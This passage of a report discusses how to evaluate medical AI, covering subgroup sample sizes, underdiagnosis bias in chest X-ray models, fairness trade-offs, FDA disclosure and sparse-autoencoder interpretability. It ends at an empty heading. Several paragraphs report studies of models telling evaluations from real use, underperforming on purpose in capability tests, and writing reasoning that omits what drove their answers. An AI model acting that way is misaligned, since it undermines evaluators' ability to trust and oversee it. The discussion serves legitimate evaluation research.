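*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a further weakness of clustering. Because developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, a network's internal representation may not separate films by the small differences in image signal that degrade its performance.

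### How many patients a subgroup result needs

If the tool finds 18 of the 20 positive films in the group discussed above, its sensitivity there is 90%, the same as overall. But the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the tool may be missing nearly a third of the group's cases or almost none. The false alarm rate is known much more precisely, because the group also has 380 films without the finding, enough to estimate specificity to within about three percentage points either way.

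To know a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points either way, testers need roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

positive cases, the number that Walston and colleagues also reach. If 4% of patients belong to the group and 5% of those have the finding, 139 positive cases means 139 / (0.04 × 0.05) = 69,500 unselected films. Walston and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis products, and judged 14 of them probably too small for an analysis by sex, although sex usually divides patients into two large groups. Even 139 cases in each group is a lenient standard for a comparison. The margin on the difference between two such groups is about seven points, so a real gap of five could easily go unnoticed.

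Testers can get around this in several ways, each with a drawback. One is enrichment, which means searching archives for positive cases from the group instead of waiting for them to turn up. It can give a good estimate of sensitivity from a few hundred films, though testers then have to use the real prevalence to recalculate the share of flags that are correct. If doctors had already diagnosed and treated most of the archived cases, the sensitivity estimate may be as inflated as the one for patients with chest drains.

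Pooling combines cases from several places, so seven hospitals with 20 positive cases each would supply 140. But the pooled result is another average. A tool that finds 95% of cases at six of the hospitals and 60% at the seventh still finds 90% overall.

Statisticians can also "borrow strength" between groups by using a model that pulls each group's estimate towards the others. Suppose the tool finds only 14 of the 20 cases in one group, or 70%, but 90% of cases elsewhere. If the model counts the result from elsewhere as 40 extra cases, 36 of them found, the group's estimate becomes (14 + 36) / (20 + 40), or 83%, with a narrower interval. That estimate is sensible if groups usually resemble each other, but the test was meant to find out whether this group resembles the others, so readers also need to see the 14 out of 20.

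Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, because some groups may appear to differ by chance. If a tool works equally well in 20 groups and each is tested at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to differ is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the tests are independent. Testing each group at 0.25% lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes real gaps even harder to detect in groups with few cases. A reasonable compromise is to name a few groups in advance and treat a gap in any other group as something to check on new data.

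### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did more than any other study to draw attention to demographic bias in medical imaging. The researchers trained models on each of three large public datasets and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They counted how often a model gave the label "no finding" to a patient who had a disease, because a triage system would send such a patient to the back of the queue.

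In the one dataset that recorded race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. But in a dataset from a US government research hospital, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although its test set had only 37 films labelled "no finding" from people over 80.

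Groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false diagnoses of disease, so the models weren't making more errors of every kind about them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models selectively underdiagnose underserved patients. But using the same threshold for all patients could produce the same pattern. Disease is much rarer among patients under 20, and if a model gives them lower scores for that reason, more of the ill ones fall below the threshold and fewer of the healthy ones rise above it. The missed diagnoses would matter just as much to those patients, but the remedy may be to change the threshold.

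The labels may also be unreliable, because software extracted them from clinical records and doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups. A model that missed the same diagnoses as the doctors would score well against such labels.

The gaps persist in newer kinds of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a model trained on images together with text, whose underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

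### Why equality on every measure is usually impossible

A requirement that a tool perform equally well in every group can mean several things, and these conflict. Suppose 20% of patients have the finding in one group of 1,000, and 5% have it in another group of the same size. The X-ray tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both.

| | Group with 20% prevalence | Group with 5% prevalence |
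|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Flags that are correct | 69% | 32% |
| Cleared patients who are ill | 2.7% | 0.6% |

The tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. But both flagged and cleared patients are much more likely to be ill in the first group than in the second. For 69% of flags to be correct in the second group at the same sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 98% there. Its maker could get closer to 69% by raising the threshold for that group, but the tool would then miss more ill patients in that group.

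The difficulty is arithmetical. If p is the prevalence in a group and V is the share of flags that are correct, then

V / (1 − V) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [p / (1 − p)].

If a tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups but prevalence differs, its positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) must also differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never finds a case. A better tool can narrow this gap.

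*Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* reports a test, at two facilities, of a tool that looks for acromegaly, a hormonal disorder, in photographs of hands. The tool's sensitivity was 89% at the first facility and 90% at the second, but 44% of its positive results were correct at the first, compared with 93% at the second. Those figures imply that roughly 11% of the people tested at the first facility had the disorder, compared with 75% at the second.

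Calibration conflicts with equal error rates across groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models predicting the "no finding" label tended to have larger calibration gaps between groups when their error rates were more equal. The correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age groups and −0.64 for racial groups.

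### Which measure should be equal

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the underdiagnosis rate because a missed patient gets no treatment. They also measured how likely a patient labelled "no finding" was to be ill. On that measure the models performed better for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones. This was nearly the reverse of the first result, so a critic and a defender of the models could each cite a correct figure.

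The dispute is partly about whose perspective to take. Someone who is ill wants the tool to find the illness, so they care about sensitivity. Someone the tool has flagged wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. A doctor who treats everyone above a 20% risk needs 20% to mean the same thing in every group. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* rejects a single rule of equality for medicine because a missed case and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. It instead recommends reducing, at the threshold in use, differences in error that lack a clinical justification.

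That seems right, and for some uses it is enough to answer the question. When the X-ray tool sends patients home without a human reading their films, unequal sensitivity means that ill people in one group go untreated more often, and a difference in the share of correct flags matters less. But people can disagree about what counts as a justification. If a disease is harder to see on films of older patients, some people will accept the resulting gap as a fact about medicine, while others will see it as a reason to build a better tool.

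Separate thresholds for each group can sometimes equalise the error rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections: small groups give poor estimates of the right threshold, people's reports of their own race vary, and the number of thresholds multiplies as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial categories and three types of insurance would require 120 thresholds, with about four positive films for each in the 10,000-film test. In some cases, exact equality would also require making the tool worse for one group without improving it for any other, and a patient in that group could reasonably object.

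### Whether a correction survives a change of hospital

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to test ways of correcting performance gaps between demographic groups. They varied the disease, the demographic characteristic, the training method and the settings. Some of the methods gave more weight to under-represented groups, and others tried to remove demographic information from what the model had learned. The corrections worked on new X-rays from the same hospital. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the better methods closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

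The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other places, including Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. For each of 16 combinations of disease and characteristic, the researchers measured how closely fairness in Boston correlated with fairness at the new sites. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. It was positive but weak in three combinations and negative in five, falling to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. Where it was negative, choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to mean choosing a less fair one elsewhere. Models whose internal features encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new sites.

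A hospital therefore can't rely on a maker's evidence of fairness from another hospital and has good reason to test the model on its own patients. But a sample from a single hospital is also the most likely to have too few positive cases from a group, for example 20 when 139 are needed.

### Changing only the patient's details or language

With a language model, a tester can change "man" to "woman" in a written case, leave every other word alone and see whether the advice changes. This isolates the effect of the patient's sex better than comparing X-rays from men and women, who also differ in many other ways. Clinicians have to decide beforehand which changes in advice would be appropriate. For example, chest pain calls for different advice at 25 than at 75, but a change in the patient's stated income should not alter the diagnosis.

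The same design can test for differences between languages. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,892 case reports from Brazilian medical journals and gave four models the same cases in Portuguese and in English. On the 2,135 cases used to test diagnosis, every model did better in English, by 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points, including Sabiá-4, which a Brazilian company built for Portuguese. A hospital in São Paulo that relied on English results would overestimate the models' diagnostic performance by about that much.

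The gap between languages mostly disappeared when the models had to list possible diagnoses, recommend tests or plan treatment. Souza and colleagues infer that language affects the recall of a single right answer more than reasoning. That inference is weak for recommending tests, because scores were below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both languages, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. The models did better on diseases endemic to Brazil than on the other cases, which one might not expect if they mainly lacked local knowledge. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

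### How often makers publish subgroup results

When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence, which is often all that a hospital can see before it talks to the maker. In the newest analysis of these summaries, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, 2026) screened 1,105 from 2021 to 2025 and reviewed 519 in detail. They found evidence on fairness in 130 of the 519 (25%), and the share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

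The 25% is a high estimate because it excludes the other 586 summaries, which Salih and colleagues set aside because they found no relevant evidence in them. Including those summaries lowers the share to about 12%. Salih and colleagues also counted measures to reduce bias as evidence, so some of the 130 summaries may contain no results by group. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a narrower definition for devices cleared up to July 2023, counting only performance reported separately for subgroups.

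| Documents | Number | Share with subgroup or fairness evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA summaries, 1995–2023 (Lin and colleagues) | 691 | 8.7% |
| FDA summaries, 2021–2025, reviewed in detail (Salih and colleagues) | 519 | 25.0% |
| Published studies of commercial radiology AI (Walston and colleagues) | 545 | 14.1% |

Of the 60 devices with subgroup results in the analysis by Lin and colleagues, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age and only 17 by race or ethnicity. Summaries more often describe the test patients than report results for each group. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that in 2024, 43.5% of summaries gave the patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. A hospital cannot tell how well a device worked for Black patients from their share of the test group.

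In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) stress that makers may submit, and the FDA may review, much that never becomes public, so a test missing from a summary may still have been done. But results a hospital can't see are of little use when it is deciding whether to buy. Lui and Wang propose that summaries name the populations that weren't assessed and give error rates by group with their uncertainty.

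### Who chooses the groups, and what happens without data

Developers and researchers usually choose the groups, based on what hospitals have recorded and what regulators have asked for. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, starts with race, sex and age because disparities in these categories are the best documented and because, it says, US policy requires reporting on them. It adds type of insurance as a sign of unequal access to care. These choices are defensible, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always match the groups defined by the most readily available data. For example, no routine record would have listed "pneumothorax without a drain" as a group.

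Patients have had a smaller part in these choices. A panel of 117 experts developed FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI. Clinicians, data scientists and engineers drafted the first recommendations, and the organisers did not specifically recruit patient advocates until the sixth round (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025, *FUTURE-AI*). The panel also replaced "diverse, heterogeneous data" with "representative data" in a recommendation on training models. Representative data have a drawback for testing, because a sample that mirrors the population might include only 20 positive cases from a group with a 4% share.

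For some groups there are hardly any data. Almost all of 34 registered trials of AI devices excluded children, and many excluded people who did not speak English, according to a report by the medical information service epocrates. Yet 30 of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had uses in children. Patients may also decline to state their race, as they are entitled to. When such details are missing, Walston and colleagues suggest that researchers run a second test on a public dataset that records them. This can expose a weakness in the model, although the patients and machines will be different from those in the first test.

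Developers can generate artificial images of under-represented patients. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on such images makes models fairer on data unlike their original training data. Artificial images are less useful for testing, because the generator learned from the same scarce data and a tool that does well on its images may still do poorly on real patients from those groups.

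### Whether to block, restrict or disclose

Suppose a larger test shows that the unsupervised X-ray tool finds 90% of cases overall but 75% in one group. Some would block the tool until its maker closes the gap, arguing that a hospital should not offer some patients a worse service. The strength of that argument depends on what those patients would get otherwise. If radiologists find 85% of the group's cases, using the tool instead would harm the group. If no one would otherwise read the films until Monday, blocking the tool might harm those patients.

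Restricting the tool is often better than either, provided staff can tell who belongs to the group. A hospital can easily send all bedside films to a radiologist, but it cannot pick out a cluster that no one knows how to describe. Restricting the tool by race would require reliable records of race and would mean treating patients differently because of it, which raises legal and moral questions.

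Disclosure alone takes the least effort and leaves the most to the user. A radiologist who knows that the tool often misses cases in older patients can read those patients' films more carefully, but a patient at home with a triage chatbot can do little with a table of error rates. A proposed federal rule in the United States would end even the duty to disclose fairness testing for AI in certified health records, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*.

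The group in which the tool found 18 of 20 cases is harder to deal with, because the hospital doesn't know whether a gap exists. The hospital could let the tool clear other patients' films while radiologists keep reading every film from this group. It could compare their readings with the tool's until it has enough positive cases to decide.

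## Accounts of how a model works inside

Comparing groups can show where a tool fails without showing why. For example, the recorded data did not explain why the model that Bissoto and colleagues tested did much better on one cluster of films with support devices than on another. An account of what the model computes might have explained the gap and indicated which other films the model would do poorly on. Some people want such an account before a hospital uses any medical model, while others think demanding one distracts from testing.

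### Four things people call an explanation

Some models are simple enough to read. Suppose a sepsis score adds two points for a fast pulse, three for low blood pressure and one for being over 65. A doctor can follow it from input to output and object to any line she thinks is wrong. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives decision trees and logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs turned into a probability) as the standard examples of such models. But reading a model doesn't show whether it is right. One well-known model of deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. That lower risk is a correct prediction of deaths under usual care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can go home.

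If a model is too complex to read, developers can produce an after-the-fact explanation of a single output. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the result. Feature scores show how much each item in a patient's record affected it. In Grote's made-up example, a warning of kidney failure is 25% due to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to creatinine, a substance in the blood that builds up when the kidneys fail.

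A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. This text is more output from the same model, and it may omit something that affected the answer, even though it reads like an explanation. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite a finding that when reasoning models use a hint in the question, their written reasoning often doesn't mention it. Similarly, a triage chatbot may write a paragraph about chest pain when its advice depended on something else.

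A mechanistic account describes the internal features and computations that cause a model's outputs. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the work to biology. Researchers divide a function into smaller ones, assign each to a part of the system, and test the assignments by intervening on those parts. Unlike a heat map, which applies to one image, a mechanistic account should hold across many images and withstand experiments designed to disprove it.

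### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its activity. These numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually reflects a mix of features rather than a single one, such as an enlarged heart. Networks store more features than they have numbers, so they spread each feature over many numbers. Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

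Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied one to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. MedCLIP turns each film into 512 numbers, x. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts these into the strengths of 8,192 candidate features:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc).

The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activity from those strengths:

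x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each feature has its own pattern of 512 numbers, and the decoder adds up the patterns in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. In the trained autoencoder, about 0.2% of the 8,192 features (roughly 16) were active at a time, yet they captured 98% of the variation in MedCLIP's activity.

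The penalty is necessary because different combinations of features can produce the same activity. Suppose a layer has only two numbers but stores three features: a chest drain with the pattern (1, 0), an enlarged heart with (−0.5, 0.87) and a hospital's marker with (−0.5, −0.87). A film produces the activity (3, 0). A drain at strength 3 rebuilds this exactly, but so does a drain at strength 4 with the other two features at strength 1, since their patterns add up to (−1, 0). The total strength is 3 in the first solution and 6 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. This is the right answer if few features tend to be present at once, as the method assumes.

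The autoencoder does not name the features, so a person or another model looks at the films that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name. Someone who has seen only the name then checks it by trying to pick out other films that activate the feature.

### Switching a feature off

A feature called "chest drain" may be active whenever a drain is visible and still have no effect on the diagnosis. To test whether it has one, researchers set the feature's strength to zero and run the rest of the network with that change. If the score for collapsed lung falls, the feature was probably contributing to it.

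The edit has to be done with some care, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activity perfectly, so feeding its edited version back into the network would remove the feature and add a rebuilding error at the same time. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting only the feature's own contribution:

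h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

Here h is the original activity, D holds the features' patterns, and z and z′ are the strengths before and after the edit. If the activity in the example were actually (3.1, 0.2), removing the drain feature, at strength 3, would leave (0.1, 0.2), the part the autoencoder failed to capture. Researchers also need comparisons, such as an equally large edit to something else, and should check outputs the feature isn't supposed to affect.

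Even a careful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed the answer through a route the model did not normally use, so it showed how to control the model but not how the model normally worked. Conversely, if the network has two routes to the same answer, switching off a feature in one of them may change nothing, even though the model was using that feature.

### The case for requiring a mechanistic account

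Testers can try a system in only some of the conditions it will be used in, so they have to predict how it will behave in the rest. Kästner and Crook argue that these predictions require knowing how the system's parts produce its behaviour. On this view, a description that leaves out the causes of the behaviour is incomplete, however many patients it covers.

Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label naming another object, such as "phone", on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as that object. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and highlighting the label would not have explained it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded both to images of things and to their written names, which made its behaviour with other labels easy to predict. The example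 is relevant to medicine because X-ray films also carry writing, such as letters marking the patient's left or right side.

The argument is right about the limits of testing but overstates what follows from them. Testers can also predict a model's behaviour without a theory of how it works when new cases resemble those already tested, as when a sample of one hospital's films represents next month's. Knowing what causes the behaviour matters most when new cases stop resembling the old ones, but researchers also discover features on a sample of inputs, and those features may not hold elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text and that failed to generalise when the same model received ordinary web text.

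An incomplete description can also be adequate. A hospital that uses the X-ray tool as a second reader, on films like those in the test, has little need to know how the tool would respond to a labelled apple.

The argument is stronger for language models, because they may be able to tell a test from real use. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of evaluations from those of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. They also cite evidence that people can prompt or train models to do badly on purpose in selected tests of dangerous capabilities. Neither result concerns medical products, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally does. But if a triage chatbot were more careful with invented patients than with real ones, testing it on more invented patients would narrow the confidence interval without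 correcting the estimate.

Researchers could look for a feature that responds to signs of a test, then switch that feature off and see whether the chatbot's advice changes. They could also test the chatbot on live cases, which would contain fewer of those signs.

### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this feature of medicine to argue against requiring explanations of AI. As Grote presents the argument, medicine and machine learning both produce useful tools before anyone understands the causes involved, so regulators should judge a model as they judge other medical interventions, preferably by a randomised trial that measures clinical benefit. On this view, an opaque model is acceptable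 if the trial shows that it helps patients.

Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting theories of how a treatment works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was wrong. A hospital could similarly skip a necessary test because it trusted a plausible account of a model's internal features.

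Another objection is that requiring readable models may mean accepting less accurate ones. Some critics call the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend it in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* because clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and even a very accurate tool does no good if doctors ignore it. How much accuracy readable models lose is also disputed. Grote doubts that very simple models will be adequate for much of clinical medicine, and thinks hybrids are more promising, such as a network for mammograms that compares cases as radiologists do.

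Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, question whether explanations can make a model transparent. If a second program explains a skin cancer classifier by relating its diagnoses to the size, shape and colour of moles, the user needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the classifier. If a third program is used to explain the second, the user needs a reason to believe that one too.

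Durán and Jongsma would instead base belief in a model's results on evidence of its reliability. Grote lists their four sources of evidence: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it. A doctor with good reason to believe that a tumour is malignant still has to decide with the patient whether to operate.

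The regress is a serious problem for an explanation that nobody can check, but less so for a mechanistic account that makes testable predictions, such as that a score will fall when researchers switch off a certain feature. If its predictions keep coming true, people can come to trust the account without understanding the autoencoder that produced it. But this is much the same reason Durán and Jongsma give for trusting an opaque model, so anyone who defends mechanistic accounts this way accepts that testing comes first.

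Heat maps do badly by this standard. Grote describes an experiment in which researchers compared heat maps from trained networks with heat maps from untrained networks with random settings. Many of the maps hardly differed, and a later study found the same problem with models for medical diagnosis. A map that looks the same when the network has learned nothing cannot be showing what the network has learned. Even an accurate heat map shows clinicians only where to look, so a bright patch over the lung could reflect a tumour or a fault in the image.

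### Whether trial results transfer

Grote replies to London that results from drug trials transfer to new settings better than results from trials of AI models. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, researchers often expect a similar effect outside it. A model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city because the cameras, patients or data labelling differ. Grote mentions a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. When staff used it in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many images impossible to grade.

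This is a good reason to doubt that one trial can settle the matter for a model. It is a weaker reason to require a mechanistic account, because the hospital in Thailand could have discovered the lighting problem by trying the model on its own patients. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. In practice, transparency helps hospitals choose which differences between them to test, since they cannot test them all.

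Grote also objects that a doctor can't tell from good average performance when to overrule the model. If she can't see what a warning is based on, she can't compare it with what she knows about the patient. That is a reason to give her some explanation of individual outputs, provided the explanation is accurate.

### What the methods deliver now

Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, name the features of their autoencoder and then use each name to pick out the films that activated the feature. MedGemma's accuracy was about 70% or higher for 21 features with distinct names, such as fluid around the right lung, compared with 50% for guessing. It did as well for only two of MedCLIP's original 512 numbers. The autoencoder had 16 times as many features as MedCLIP had numbers, so more of them could be expected to reach 70%, but accuracy was also generally higher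 for its features.

The improvement was small by another measure. Renzulli and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's correlations were spread across medical findings, and the average fell from 2.38 to 2.25 bits. That is like going from a feature linked equally to 5.2 findings to one linked equally to 4.8.

One of the 21 features combined a severe collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found that a chest X-ray model often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and a feature like this one could produce that failure. But the evidence from MedCLIP is correlational, so it doesn't show that the feature causes any output.

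Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, worked with 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. With only ten features, they kept 87.8% of the AUC that a medical image model achieved in recognising anatomy (about 0.80, compared with 0.907 for the full model). That percentage overstates how much performance was kept, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten features kept 73% of the full model's advantage over chance. The scans showed normal anatomy, and another AI model rather than clinicians judged whether the features' names fitted. The study therefore doesn't show whether such features could explain how a model detects disease.

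In the most ambitious recent study, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open language models up to 8,617 hospital discharge notes, each with a diagnosis code assigned by a trained coder. They grouped the codes into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulation, and looked for features that distinguished each category from the rest. In one family of models, the best single features distinguished them with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92. These features responded to more than vocabulary. All ten of the best features for a category were active on full notes, but on average fewer than three were active on the bare name of a diagnosis, and fewer than one on notes from the neighbouring category.

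Vaidyanathan and colleagues then strengthened these directions inside the models, which produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in the same family. In a blinded comparison, clinicians' preferences matched feature strength 76% of the time where the differences in strength were largest. The change in diagnoses is better evidence of causation than a correlation, since it followed an intervention. The categories are still very broad, so knowing that a model represents diseases of the circulation doesn't show whether it will miss a particular patient's heart attack.

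Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal features encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals, and Wesp and colleagues later found features that captured demographic characteristics. A maker might therefore hope to find a feature tied to race and remove it, but it can be hard to tell what a feature stands for. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron active for every doctor could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and the only way to tell is to test the model on text where some doctors aren't men or some men aren't doctors.

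The same could happen in a hospital where most Black patients have their X-rays taken at the bedside. A feature that seems to respond to race might instead respond to the use of a portable X-ray machine, and removing that feature could make the model worse at reading bedside films without making it fairer.

### Unstable and inert features

Lee and colleagues, citing Paulo and Belrose, note that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. If one team's autoencoder contains a "chest drain" feature and another's does not, a regulator can't easily tell whether the feature comes from the model or from the method. Broader patterns may be more stable. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on a medical version of one of their models, its directions for the 17 disease categories had an average similarity of 0.835 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

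Other features match something real in the model but have no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy network with known features and trained autoencoders on it. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 features that matched a true one were inert, meaning they were never active when the true feature was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 were inert, including near-perfect matches. Bal also checked a published autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It matched only 7 of the 83 concepts he tried, and 1 of those matches was inert. With so few matches, the true share of inert ones could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

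Researchers may find the right information inside a model and still be unable to use it to correct the output. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues (2026) that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well the researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal activity and how well the model's output reflected it.

Lee and colleagues propose that an internal account should meet three standards before it counts as an evaluation. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears in repeated runs; and predictive, meaning that it forecasts failures nobody has yet seen. They rate four common families of methods as follows.

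| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which have to predict named concepts before giving an answer | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how the model weights parts of its input | No | No | No |
| Probes, simple classifiers that read a property from internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

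None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and a particular study may do better than its family. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. A rule requiring a mechanistic account for every medical model would therefore demand something that nobody can yet reliably supply.

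### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

An imperfect explanation could still help a doctor notice that a tool is wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Grote describes a study in which medical students learned from heat maps to look at signs they would otherwise have missed. The researchers left open whether this reduces diagnostic errors. In 2023 Grote knew of no study that had tested the benefits of such explanations for medical professionals in realistic clinical settings.

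Explanations of how a model works may also cause harm. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot mistakes even in quite simple, readable models, because they had too much information to take in. A busy doctor may make more errors if she has to check an explanation as well as a recommendation.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, discussed these problems with clinicians, companies and academics at a workshop in March 2025. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency uses real products to explore regulatory problems. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes how participants compared three ways of explaining OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments: a written statement of how it works, a step-by-step display of its reasoning, and charts of the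 factors that influenced an output.

The participants agreed that explanations should suit their audience. Developers need to find faults, while patients mostly want a plain account of how someone reached a decision about their care. Participants warned that too little explanation can lead to blind trust and too much can overwhelm people. Some thought a little knowledge might make users overconfident. They supported screens that show a summary first and give more detail on request.

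These are informed opinions. The workshop did not measure whether any explanation helped clinicians catch errors, and its report is not MHRA policy. The participants recommended testing explanations carefully with the people who will use them. Researchers could do this by showing doctors a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and counting how many wrong ones they accept and right ones they reject.

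### Evidence or gate

Konrad and colleagues argue that mechanistic evidence should inform a decision to use AI, but that the decision should not depend on it. They call the opposite view the open-box fallacy. A mechanistic account isn't necessary if people can check a product's outputs independently, and it isn't sufficient because a well-understood model can still be used on the wrong patients without monitoring.

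They compare AI with surgeons. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's brain before allowing her to operate. Hospitals rely on her training, her examinations and her results, and can stop her from operating if those results are bad. For AI, Konrad and colleagues propose six requirements: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to challenge decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing the product. Each gets a 1 if it is present and documented and a 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six,

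VC_min = min(v₁, …, v₆).

A single missing safeguard therefore blocks approval, however good the others are.

The comparison with surgeons is helpful but imperfect, because past results are weaker evidence of how a model will perform in a new place than of how a surgeon will, as Grote's reply to London also implies. People have long experience of how human skill carries over between hospitals, and a surgeon is unlikely to operate worse because the label on a film has changed.

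Konrad and colleagues accept, however, that examining a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives. They call mechanistic evidence necessary where it is the only reliable signal, so in those cases it would be required before clinical use. They therefore seem to reject a single rule for every product. The X-ray tool's outputs can be checked against a panel of radiologists, so it has less need of an internal account than a language model that may behave differently when it recognises a test.

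### One finding that should change a decision and one that should not

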